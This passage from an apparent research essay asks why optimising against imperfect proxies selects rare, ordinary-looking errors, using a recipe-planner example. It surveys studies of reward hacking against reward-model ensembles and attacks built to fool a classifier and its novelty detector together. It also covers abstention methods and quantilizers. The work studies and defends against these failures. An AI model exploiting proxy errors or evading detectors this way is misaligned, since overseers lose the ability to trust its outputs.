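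Retraining also comes too late when one choice does lasting harm. Suppose a planner designs a canning process for a factory, and search raises the chance of an unsafe design from 0.001% to 1%. If the design is unsafe, a million tins could reach the shops before anyone falls ill, and retraining the planner then would only make later designs safer. The argument about rare errors matters most for decisions like this.

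Many low-stakes decisions can still add up to a bad result. Christiano warned that a situation could deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". A planner could make every dinner slightly less nourishing to save a few minutes, and no one would have a reason to change the label on any single meal.

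## What have experiments found?

No published study appears to have tested the whole argument by combining a rare error, a working novelty detector and a search in the same system. Researchers have tested parts of it, mostly with errors far more common than in the beans example.

### Searching inside a known distribution

To tell whether an error is typical, researchers need to know which distribution the data came from, and nobody knows this for photographs or recipes. Madan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by making their own data. In their simplest task, a network had to tell two kinds of point apart. Every coordinate of the first kind was a random number between −10 and 10, and every coordinate of the second kind was between 20 and 40. The ranges don't overlap, so any one coordinate is enough to separate the two kinds.

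Nearly all the tested networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly. Starting from one of these points, the search generated a batch of nearby points, kept those on which the network was least sure of the right answer, and generated the next batch around them. A misclassified point counted as an error only if it was still within the range for its kind. Unless the training set was very large, the search found an error from almost every starting point.

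The network's initial weights mattered as well as the amount of data. One network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, largely resisted the search. The researchers retrained it several times, changing either the training points or the initial weights. The search succeeded from 8% of its starting points on average when the training points were freshly drawn, and from 99% when the training points were the same but the initial weights were different. Engineers could therefore train two networks on the same data and see nearly perfect test scores for both, without knowing that a search could easily find many errors in one of them.

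This is strong evidence that an accurate proxy can be wrong within the range of its training data. It is weaker evidence that the errors look typical. All points of one kind have the same density, so a density detector wouldn't flag any of the errors. But the paper's plots show the errors close to the boundary between the two kinds. In 100 dimensions, the coordinates of a random point of the first kind nearly always average between −1.2 and 1.2. If the search reached an error by raising many coordinates until the overall average was 5, that would be almost nine standard deviations from normal, and a simple detector could flag it. The search also stopped at the first error it found, which the network probably got wrong by only a small margin, so a confidence detector might catch it too. Madan and colleagues didn't run any detectors.

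They also rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories, choosing the camera and lighting settings at random from known ranges. The search could then change either the camera or the lights.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Searches that found an error by moving the camera | Searches that found an error by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
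| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

For the first network, the successful searches moved the camera by an average of only 1.83% of its range, or changed the lighting by 6.52%. But errors were not rare. The network misclassified a quarter of ordinary images, so ten independent random draws would include an error 94% of the time. The searches also showed that an error usually lay very close to an image the network classified correctly.

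The networks' errors were also spread across the camera settings with no clear pattern, whereas people find upside-down objects harder to recognise. A detector that flagged unusual viewpoints would have missed most of these errors.

### Realistic errors and ordinary test errors

In the table, the more accurate networks generally resisted the search better, which fits an earlier result from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They assumed that realistic images form a *manifold*, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. They knew this surface exactly for one set of images, which they made by shifting, slanting, resizing and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained generative models to approximate it.

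An ordinary attack, which can change every pixel slightly, almost always left the manifold of realistic images. The realistic letter closest to an attacked one was nearly always the original. The researchers then restricted the search to realistic images by adjusting the settings that generate an image, such as a letter's rotation, instead of its pixels. Errors were much harder to find this way, but the search still found them.

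The researchers trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As more data lowered the test error, the search over realistic images succeeded less often, while pixel attacks succeeded about as often as before. They concluded that errors on realistic images are generalisation errors, the kind an ordinary test measures.

This supports the claim that some errors are typical-looking. On the handwritten characters, the results of pixel attacks were clearly further from the manifold than the realistic errors, so a detector that measured this distance would catch many of the first and pass many of the second. But it also offers some hope, because ordinary improvements in accuracy seem to remove errors of the kind that the detector misses. Generating fresh realistic errors throughout training improved accuracy further, especially when there were few training images. (Adding one batch of discovered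 errors did not help Madan and colleagues.)

It's doubtful whether the relationship holds for very rare errors. Stutz and colleagues compared networks whose test errors were common enough to measure, but Gilmer and colleagues' network made no errors on 20 million test points from the spheres, and a search still found errors. The evidence from real images is also less clear than the evidence from the letters, because the relationship was weaker for clothing and most of the supposedly realistic errors on faces didn't look very realistic.

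### Is the search or the proxy to blame?

Chemists looking for a drug can train a model to predict whether a molecule will act on a particular protein, then run a search that designs molecules the model scores highly. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) described ways this goes wrong that the usual performance measures don't reveal. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) re-examined one of those experiments and reached a different conclusion.

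In the original experiment, Renz and colleagues split a set of tested molecules into two random halves. They trained one model on the first half and used its scores to guide the search. They also trained two control models, one on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the second half. All three were random forests, which are collections of decision trees. A molecule's score was the share of trees that classified it as active.

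As the search went on, the guiding model's scores rose, while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues took this to mean that the search was exploiting peculiarities of the guiding model that were unrelated to whether a molecule worked.

Langevin and colleagues tested whether the models had ever agreed about high-scoring molecules. They repeated the experiment but held out a tenth of the molecules and added close chemical variants of them. Among the top scorers in this held-out set, the guiding model and the control trained on the other half of the data already differed by about 0.3 on average. For the protein EGFR, the control gave less than 0.2 to molecules that the guiding model scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

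They could then predict the control scores for a search that only moved toward higher guiding scores. For each guiding score that came up during the search, they drew control scores from the untouched molecules with similar guiding scores. This is the same reasoning as the integral for best-of-n, where a search changes how often each score u comes up but not the errors at that score. The actual control scores never fell below the predicted range. The results therefore gave no reason to think the search had exploited something new, though it might have.

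Langevin and colleagues then set up two tasks in which the models agreed from the start. For the protein JAK2, they doubled the number of trees and required each final branch of a tree to cover at least three training molecules instead of one. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. They also started the searches from the molecules they had kept back, whereas the original study had used a random sample from a large database. After these changes, the same search methods produced no major gap between the guiding and control scores.

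They blamed the models, and the improvement under the same search methods supports that explanation. But the argument about rare errors requires only that errors already be concentrated among high scorers, as Langevin and colleagues found, not that the search find new ways to exploit its model's errors.

Their remedy may not work for errors like the beans. Nobody synthesised the new molecules, so agreement with a control model was the only evidence that the scores were right. Pairing similar molecules makes the two halves of the data nearly alike, and models that learn from nearly the same examples can share a mistake. If neither half contains a bean recipe, both models may approve one. The rule about final branches could make such errors more likely, because a tree that needs three similar examples to form a final branch can't make one for a dangerous recipe it has seen only once.

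The datasets were also small. The original three had between 667 and 842 molecules, of which between 40 and 140 were active, and the ALDH1 task had 64 in each half. Even when the models agreed, some of the designs were poor chemistry, with repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. A chemist would spot these flaws immediately, so these designs are closer to odd-looking inputs than to ordinary-looking ones.

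### Errors among the answers a search selects

Researchers can sample many ordinary answers to one question from a language model and check the one that a search selects. Studies of reward models by Gui, Yano and their colleagues measured how errors vary with the score. Other studies have counted the errors that search selects.

Two early studies showed that more sampling has limited value when the check is imperfect. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the samples eventually included a right answer for over 95% of problems, but choosing among them with a reward model stopped improving results at around 100 samples because the reward model failed to pick out the right answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied wrong programs that pass a set of tests. Even if sampling took no compute, the best number of attempts was three or fewer. If accepting a wrong program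 did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was zero for almost all the models.

A checker can approve a mathematical answer that a person would reject after reading the solution. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that these false approvals persisted at every number of samples tested and were more common on harder problems. General-purpose models produced more of them than models specialised in mathematics.

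In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the checker approved one. Human experts and two language models then judged a sample of the approved solutions.

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to human experts | According to a 32-billion-parameter model | According to a 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
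| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The increase follows from simple arithmetic. Let a be the chance that the model solves a problem correctly, and f the chance that the checker approves a wrong solution. If the checker approves every correct solution, the share of approved solutions that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-a)f}{a+(1-a)f}.$$

With f = 5%, this share is about 5% when half of the model's attempts are correct and about 49% when only one in 20 is. A solution that appears after many failures is probably for a problem the model finds hard, and approved solutions to hard problems are more often wrong.

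But the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If a system keeps trying one problem until a solution is approved, a solution approved on the eighth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than one approved on the first. Rao and colleagues therefore show that errors accumulate on hard problems, which matters to anyone who trains a model on the approved solutions. They don't show that searching harder on one problem makes the chosen solution more likely to be wrong. A best-of-n search that ranks solutions by score could have that effect if wrong solutions tended to score higher.

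It's also hard to say how common these false approvals are. *Large Language Monkeys* reported that over 90% of the reasoning its researchers graded was sound, even on problems where right answers were rare. The studies used different models and problems, and perhaps different standards for a sound solution. The table suggests that language models are a poor substitute for human graders, since one of the two models found about half as many wrong solutions as the experts and the other about a quarter as many. An error rate of 28% is 28,000 times that of the beans.

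### Adding novelty to the score

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report the experiment closest to the argument as a whole. They had a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose the best of up to 512 answers. Accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers grew. They blamed the fall on unusual answers that the reward model overrated.

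To measure how unusual an answer was, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary answers from the language model. The second network should predict well for answers like those it learned from and badly for others. If r̂ is the reward model's score for an answer y to a question x, and α is the squared error of the prediction, the search picks the answer with the highest value of

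$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y),$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table gives accuracy with 512 answers to choose from. The novelty measure had learned only from answers to the school problems.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Lowest novelty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
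| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

These results count against the argument as a general account of how search goes wrong. The penalty cut the share of wrong choices on the school problems from 28.5% to 18.9%, and it would have done little if most of the errors that the search favoured had looked typical. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and taking the least unusual answer worked best, so the reward model must have been very poor at identifying correct answers there.

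The result depended on what the detector measured. When Yu and colleagues had the second network predict a random network's features instead, the best final accuracy on the school problems was 74.9%. A novelty measure built from the reward model's own features did better, perhaps because it responds to differences that affect the score.

The experiment couldn't have revealed an error like the beans, because with 512 candidates, only about 0.5% of searches would include an error that occurs once in 100,000 answers. The method also relies on α being small for typical answers and large for the ones that the reward model overrates. An answer that is both typical and overrated gets almost no penalty, so it keeps its advantage. The novelty measure only changed the ranking and never triggered a human review. A person who reviewed the most unusual winners might have caught more errors, but the paper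 doesn't report how many of the remaining wrong answers would have been flagged for review.

### Fooling a classifier and its detector together

A search that accounts for the detector's score can also undermine the detector. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this with a detector that measures novelty indirectly. It alters an image in six mild ways, such as blurring it or rotating it by two degrees, and checks whether the classifier's label and confidence stay the same. If they change a lot, the detector treats the prediction as suspect.

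The researchers first attacked 14 image classifiers without taking the detector into account. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255, the detector separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The classifiers' own confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack made them highly confident in the wrong label.

For four of the classifiers, they then gave the attack a second aim, which was to keep the wrong label stable under the six alterations. A weight set how much this aim counted.

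| Largest change to each colour value | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC for attacked against clean images | AUROC for wrong against right labels on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 4 steps | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 4 steps | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8 steps | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 8 steps | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 8 steps | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 |

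With a weight of 5, attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, so detection fell far below chance. But over 90% of those attacks had failed to change the label, so the low figure mostly reflects failed attacks. Among attacked images, the detector still separated wrong labels from correct ones well. Kalita and Singh concluded that their attack could fool the classifier or keep the label stable, but could rarely do both.

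The middle setting is more worrying for anyone who relies on such a detector, because most attacks still succeeded and detection was noticeably worse. The researchers tried only one way of combining the two aims, and they don't claim that the detector would withstand a better one.

These attacks start from an image that the classifier labels correctly and change its pixels to create an error, and those changes tend to leave traces. A recipe planner doesn't face the same trade-off because the bean recipe already gets past both the classifier and the detector, and the planner only has to find it.

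The preprint's results on unattacked images are more relevant to the beans. In one group of classifiers, the detector was worse than plain confidence at finding ordinary mistakes (average AUROC 0.82 versus 0.88). Each test run included about 600 images on which the classifier was at least 90% confident, and it misclassified about 15 of them. Checking whether the label stayed the same under the six alterations was barely better than chance at identifying those mistakes (AUROC 0.51). Checking stability helped with noisy images, but only when the researchers had labelled examples of similar noise to learn from.

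Kalita and Singh also created an under-represented group on purpose. They removed 98% of the training pictures for two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, then tested the classifier on equal numbers from every class. The share of pictures from those two classes that it correctly labelled fell from 77% to 9%. Yet its labels for them remained almost as stable, with the six alterations leaving a label unchanged 82% of the time, compared with 87% before the removal.

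The same thing seemed to happen in a collection of retinal scans, where nothing had been deliberately removed. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen (deposits under the retina). One classifier recognised 12% of the drusen scans in the test, and its wrong answers were as stable as its others. However, these groups were much larger than the bean recipes, and no search selected the images.

### The missing experiment

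Planting an error this way would also let researchers test the whole argument. They could leave a known group out of the training labels, check that the proxy wrongly approves it, and then mix the group into the candidates at a rate of one in 100,000. They would know exactly which choices were wrong, so they wouldn't need to discover a rare error first. They could then set a novelty detector to flag 1% of ordinary candidates and record how many of the wrong choices it missed.

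The experiment would need only a modest amount of computation. If the planted errors always outscored everything else, best-of-1,000 would choose a planted error in about 1% of searches. A thousand searches, which would use a million candidates, should then produce about ten wrong choices, compared with 0.01 expected from a thousand random draws. Errors with a smaller advantage would need more searches. With a gain of 1.5 standard deviations, for example, the rate would fall to about 0.05%.

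Choosing the scores would be harder, because researchers who decided how much the planted error raised the score would largely decide the result. A fair test would need a task whose scores already existed for another reason, such as the cost of a plan or the running time of a program. It would also need several kinds of planted error, including some that nobody expected a search to favour.

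## Does asking for help when hypotheses disagree close the gap?

A novelty detector passes the unboiled beans because they look like the training data. In *disagreement-based abstention*, the system instead keeps several hypotheses that all fit the training data, and it stops and asks for help when they give different answers about an input, even if that input looks ordinary.

### The tank classifier

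The usual illustration is a story about a military neural network. Arbital calls the story an old fable, and it's best to treat it as one. In the version Taylor and colleagues retell, the US Army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well with so little data that the researchers became suspicious. Every picture of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every picture of an American one from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. In Arbital's version, the network had to find tanks hidden in a forest.

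Similar mistakes do happen, though. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

The labelled tank pictures fit "tank type" and "brightness" equally well. This is an *inductive ambiguity*, meaning the labels don't show which of several plausible rules the labeller had in mind. A useful learner would detect that its training pictures included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request a label for one.

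Asking questions isn't enough if they all assume the same rule. In Arbital's example, a learner that identifies tanks by brightness shows the user meaningless images of medium brightness to find the boundary. The user says that these aren't tanks, and the learner concludes that tanks need brighter pictures. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on predicting people's answers, warns that learners that look for the most ambiguous questions may ask "weird" ones. A recipe planner is less likely to have this problem if it asks only about dinners it is about to serve.

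### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a strict form of disagreement-based abstention called KWIK learning. The learner receives one input at a time and must either give the right answer or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the answer. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the learner can output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

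For a finite set of hypotheses H and answers without errors, the simplest method is:

1. Start with every hypothesis in H.
2. When an input arrives, work out what each remaining hypothesis says about it.
3. If they all agree, give that answer.
4. If they disagree, ask, then discard every hypothesis that the reply refutes.

Suppose the recipe classifier has two hypotheses, "bean dishes are safe" and "bean dishes are safe if the beans were boiled". Both fit all 100,000 of its labelled recipes, because none happens to include unboiled beans. The planner then proposes the slow-cooker recipe without the boiling step. The hypotheses disagree about this recipe, so the system asks a person, without using a novelty score. The person says the dish is unsafe, so the system discards "bean dishes are safe" and never needs to ask about beans again.

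Search even helps here because it finds disagreements sooner, just as it exposes errors sooner in a system that people keep retraining. In the worst case, a system using best-of-1,000 would probably ask about the beans within the first few hundred dinners, and the person would answer before anyone ate them.

Every question removes at least one hypothesis, and a correct reply never removes the true one, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer. This holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. This guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how hard the planner searches, unlike the limits on best-of-n errors, which grew with n.

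Li, Littman and Walsh developed the method partly for agents that explore. In one of their examples, an agent looking for the cheapest route provisionally assumes that a road of unknown cost is free, which encourages it to try the road. A cook that explored this way would serve the beans to find out what happened. The method works as a safeguard only if the system asks someone who already knows.

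### What the guarantee needs

The true hypothesis has to be in the set. Suppose the system can't represent whether the cook boiled the beans, like the network that had no features for telling dogs from cats. Then no hypothesis can depend on boiling, and all of them may approve the dangerous recipe. The learner discovers this problem only if the replies refute every hypothesis, and it gets no replies about inputs on which the hypotheses agree. Li, Littman and Walsh left this case open. According to Taylor and colleagues, a later version of KWIK handles some cases where no hypothesis is correct. However, even for linear rules, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

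The person's replies also have to be right. If the person believes that a slow cooker makes any bean safe, one wrong reply permanently removes the true hypothesis. The system then serves unboiled beans without asking again, because it asks only when hypotheses disagree and only one is left.

If the wrong replies are occasional accidents, the system can ask repeatedly, but this takes many queries. Under the bound that Li, Littman and Walsh use, estimating the probability of a yes-or-no result to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 observations. The system would also have to ask repeatedly about a recipe that doesn't say whether the beans are tinned or dried.

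The set of hypotheses must also be small enough. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one customer starts fights and another can prevent them. With 20 customers there are 380 possible pairs, so the learner needs at most 379 questions to predict whether a fight will break out in any of about a million possible groups. But if it takes 1,000 bits to specify a hypothesis, |H| is about 10³⁰¹. The limit on questions depends on |H| itself, whereas the bound on error rates for a finite class used its natural logarithm, which is only 693 here.

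Some simple rules do require that many questions. Suppose a dinner is safe only if the cook completes every step on an unknown list drawn from 40 possible steps. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2²⁰ questions, or about a million. A learner that treats every doubtful dinner as unsafe can learn the rule with at most 41 mistakes, all of them safe dinners it rejected, provided someone points out each mistake.

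Turning down a safe dinner does a cook little harm, so the planner could serve only the recipes that every remaining hypothesis classifies as safe. This would be a conservative concept much like Yudkowsky's, and under the same assumptions it would be as safe as asking. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies a more general compromise, in which the learner may make some mistakes in exchange for saying "I don't know" less often. This compromise is less useful when a single wrong approval could poison someone.

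### How often would it ask?

Steve Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient* measures how much a set of nearly correct hypotheses can disagree. Let h be the true rule and V_r the set of hypotheses that differ from h on at most a fraction r of inputs from D. The disagreement region, DIS(V_r), contains every input on which at least two hypotheses in V_r give different answers. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, defines the coefficient as

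$$\theta = \sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr_{x\sim D}(x\in \mathrm{DIS}(V_r))}{r}.$$

If every remaining hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction r of ordinary inputs, the system asks about at most a fraction θr of them. When the coefficient θ is small, rare errors therefore lead to few questions. The table gives Hanneke's examples, in which D is uniform, and a worst case from *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024).

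| Possible rules | Disagreement coefficient |
|---|---|
| A single cut-off between 0 and 1 | 2 |
| An interval of width w between 0 and 1 | The larger of 4 and 1/w |
| A flat boundary through the centre of a sphere in d dimensions | Between 0.79√d and 3.14√d |
| n rules that each differ from the truth on a separate 1/n of inputs | n |

For a flat boundary in 500 dimensions, the coefficient is at most about 70. If each remaining hypothesis had an error rate of 0.00001, the system would ask about at most 0.07% of ordinary inputs, fewer than a novelty detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag.

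The interval is more like the beans. In the unit square from the section on novelty detectors, the intended concept rejected a strip 0.00001 wide, for which the coefficient is 100,000. Suppose each of the system's hypotheses marks a single vertical strip as unsafe, with any position and width, and its 100,000 labelled points are all safe. Any strip narrow enough to fit between neighbouring points is consistent with those labels. For every new point, some remaining hypothesis marks it unsafe and another marks it safe, so the system has to ask about every point. Once a labelled point falls inside the real strip, the remaining strips must contain that point and exclude its safe neighbours, so the system asks about only roughly 0.002% of the square.

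Finding the first example therefore takes most of the effort. The two-hypothesis system avoided that effort because someone had already suspected that boiling mattered. A system with a hypothesis for every possible missing step would ask for help almost constantly, while one with only a few hypotheses would rarely ask but might lack the right one. I think this trade-off is the main weakness of the approach.

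Researchers still use the coefficient. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on it for decision trees, and *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies it to learned rewards. But the coefficient describes inputs drawn from D. If a search makes some inputs up to M times as likely as they are under D, the system may ask for help on a fraction of its choices as large as Mθr. Some of those extra questions are useful, as with the beans, but a planner with many hypotheses could spend most of its time waiting for replies.

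### When every hypothesis makes the same mistake

A neural network has far too many possible settings for a system to keep every one that fits the data, so engineers train a few networks, called an *ensemble*, and compare their answers. If all the networks approve the same wrong option, the system detects no disagreement and doesn't ask for help.

Search then works against the safeguard. Suppose an ensemble disagrees about 90% of the recipes in B, but all its members approve the other 10%, which have a probability of one in a million. A planner that drops every disputed recipe and keeps searching will serve only beans that the whole ensemble approves. If beans always win, the results are:

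| Candidates compared | One classifier | Ensemble that exposes 90% of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

The ensemble makes the search ten times safer, but a search ten times as long cancels the improvement. A planner might also favour shared errors even if it isn't programmed to drop disputed recipes. If it counts the wait for a reply as part of a recipe's preparation time, it will prefer recipes on which the ensemble agrees, whether or not they are safe.

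Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave evidence on shared errors in *Helping or Herding?*. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they made 25 reward models by pretraining five networks from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuning each five times. On ordinary test data, the 25 models' accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks that used human preferences.

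This was encouraging for ensembles, since disagreement appeared when the models had to choose. The researchers combined five models at a time and used the combined score to pick summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model then compared these with summaries from the original language model, and preferred the chosen ones this often:

| Scoring by | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
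| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

Models that shared their pretraining also tended to overrate each other's choices, so fine-tuning with a new random seed isn't enough to make their errors independent. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their average penalises disagreement, but this generally did about as well as using the average alone.

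Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models against the ensembles and found five changes in the outputs that ensembles did not prevent. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data looked like lists. After training with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the task was general quality, and became shorter and less numerically detailed when the task was factual accuracy. The individual members of each ensemble showed the same tendencies.

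The lists are especially useful because one answer in list form looks ordinary, so a detector that checks one answer at a time is unlikely to flag it. The problem is visible only in the proportion of answers that are lists. But these errors were very common, and Eisenstein and colleagues thought they arose because the language model had moved far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same way. The study therefore shows that ensembles can share errors that search exploits, but not how often they would share one like the beans.

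It also shows how evaluation can miss a shared error. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they instead used a different language model that hadn't been trained on this data, they found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

These reward models had at most 3 billion parameters. Much of the later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need or use their uncertainty better. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that share most of a network between members, average the weights of several models or combine specialised parts of one model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds uncertainty about the reward into the training of the language model. These changes don't help much if the members are all confident about the same mistake.

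Simple arithmetic explains why adding members has limited value. If each of k models has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites concurrent work showing that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never. Abstaining when the models disagree fails only when all of them are wrong together, so engineers would need to directly measure how often that happens. For an error as rare as the beans,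 that would take a very large test.

The same paper cites an early result by Gleave and Irving, who used ensembles to choose which language-model responses people should label. This did no better than choosing at random. They suspected this was because the ensemble members all started from the same pretrained model.

### Forcing hypotheses apart

One way to avoid shared errors is to train the hypotheses to disagree. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called DivDis, for "diversify and disambiguate". In their running example, every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. The system also has unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use it, including some cows in the desert.

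DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called *heads*, which each act as a separate classifier. Every head must fit the labelled pictures, but the heads should give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled ones. Leaving out an optional term that stops a head from giving every picture the same label, the training minimises

$$\sum_i \text{loss}(f_i) + \lambda\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i,f_j),$$

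where f_i is the i-th head and λ sets how much independence counts. I is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which is zero when the answers are independent. Simply rewarding opposite answers wouldn't work as well, because two heads could both look at the background and reach opposite conclusions. After this training, a person labels a few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

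In one test, the labelled pictures showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. The table gives the accuracy of methods using two heads or two networks on the worst combination of bird and background.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then choosing the better network | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two ordinary networks hardly helped because both had learned roughly the same thing. In a simpler test, networks trained separately all relied on a similar mix of the available features, while the DivDis heads used different ones. But DivDis wasn't always better. On a standard test with pictures of faces, its worst-group accuracy was 55%, compared with 81% for another method whose settings the researchers had chosen using group labels. Without those labels, the other method's was 41%.

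For the beans, the main difficulty is the unlabelled data. DivDis needs examples in which the competing features predict different labels, such as the cow in the desert. Unlabelled recipes are easy to collect, but only about three in 300,000 would leave out the boiling. Those three would have almost no effect on the mutual information, so training would probably make the heads' predictions differ on something more common.

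Hypotheses may disagree about a great many features. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes pictures with a zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use any of hundreds of curves and strokes. Armstrong proposes using unlabelled data to find which features occur separately, and therefore which distinctions matter. If that data hardly ever contains unboiled beans, it won't show that boiling matters.

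Some successors to DivDis use disagreement mainly to detect unusual inputs. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains heads to develop different biases on unlabelled data and treats examples they disagree on as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clean images and disagree on blurred ones. Both methods may detect unusual inputs well, but there is no particular reason to expect heads trained to disagree on blurred images to disagree on a sharp image of something that merely looks safe. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) is closer to DivDis's original aim. It keeps many reward heads and gives more weight to those that best fit a small set of labels from the current user or task.

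The recipe planner's own choices would be a more promising source of unlabelled data. In the worst case, 10,000 choices from best-of-1,000 would include about 100 recipes with unboiled beans, compared with 0.1 in 10,000 random recipes. Engineers could collect these choices without cooking any of them, train the heads to disagree about them, and show the most disputed ones to a person. That would give the heads a much better chance of separating "bean dishes are safe" from "bean dishes are safe if the beans were boiled". It would help less with an error that search makes only slightly more common, because that error would still be rare among the planner's choices.

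## Do limits on the search, or checks on what it picks, close the gap?

A system that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree can still search without limit among the options that all of them rate as acceptable. Designers could limit that search, or leave it unlimited and check what it selects.

### Picking from the top thousandth

One of the eight open problems that Taylor and colleagues listed, "mild optimization", was how to design a system that stops when it has done its task fairly well instead of looking for the best possible result. Jessica Taylor had recently proposed the quantilizer as an answer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, but whose goal leaves out the harm of causing a crash.

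A *q-quantilizer* sorts the options by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.001, the planner would pick a random recipe from the easiest 0.1% of those that people write. Let c(x) be the harm that option x does, which is never negative, and let T be the top fraction. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every option in T by 1/q and never picks anything else, so its expected harm is

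$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{x\in T} D(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_{x} D(x)\,c(x),$$

which is at most 1/q times the expected harm of a random draw from D. If c is 1 for options in B and 0 for the rest, the chance of choosing from B is at most ε/q. For the beans, that is 0.00001/0.001, or 1%.

Best-of-1,000 has the same ceiling, but a quantilizer's ceiling doesn't rise when the planner gets more computing power. Engineers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing a million recipes and picking at random from the best 1,000. If bean recipes always score highest, about ten of those 1,000 will be bean recipes, so the chance of picking one is still 1%. Best-of-1,000,000 would almost always pick one. The table assumes, as before, that the work in a recipe follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes.

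| Method | Average work saved (minutes) | Chance of beans if they always win |
|---|---|---|
| Random recipe | 0 | 0.001% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 53 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 67 | 1% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 65 | 1% |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 97 | over 99.99% |

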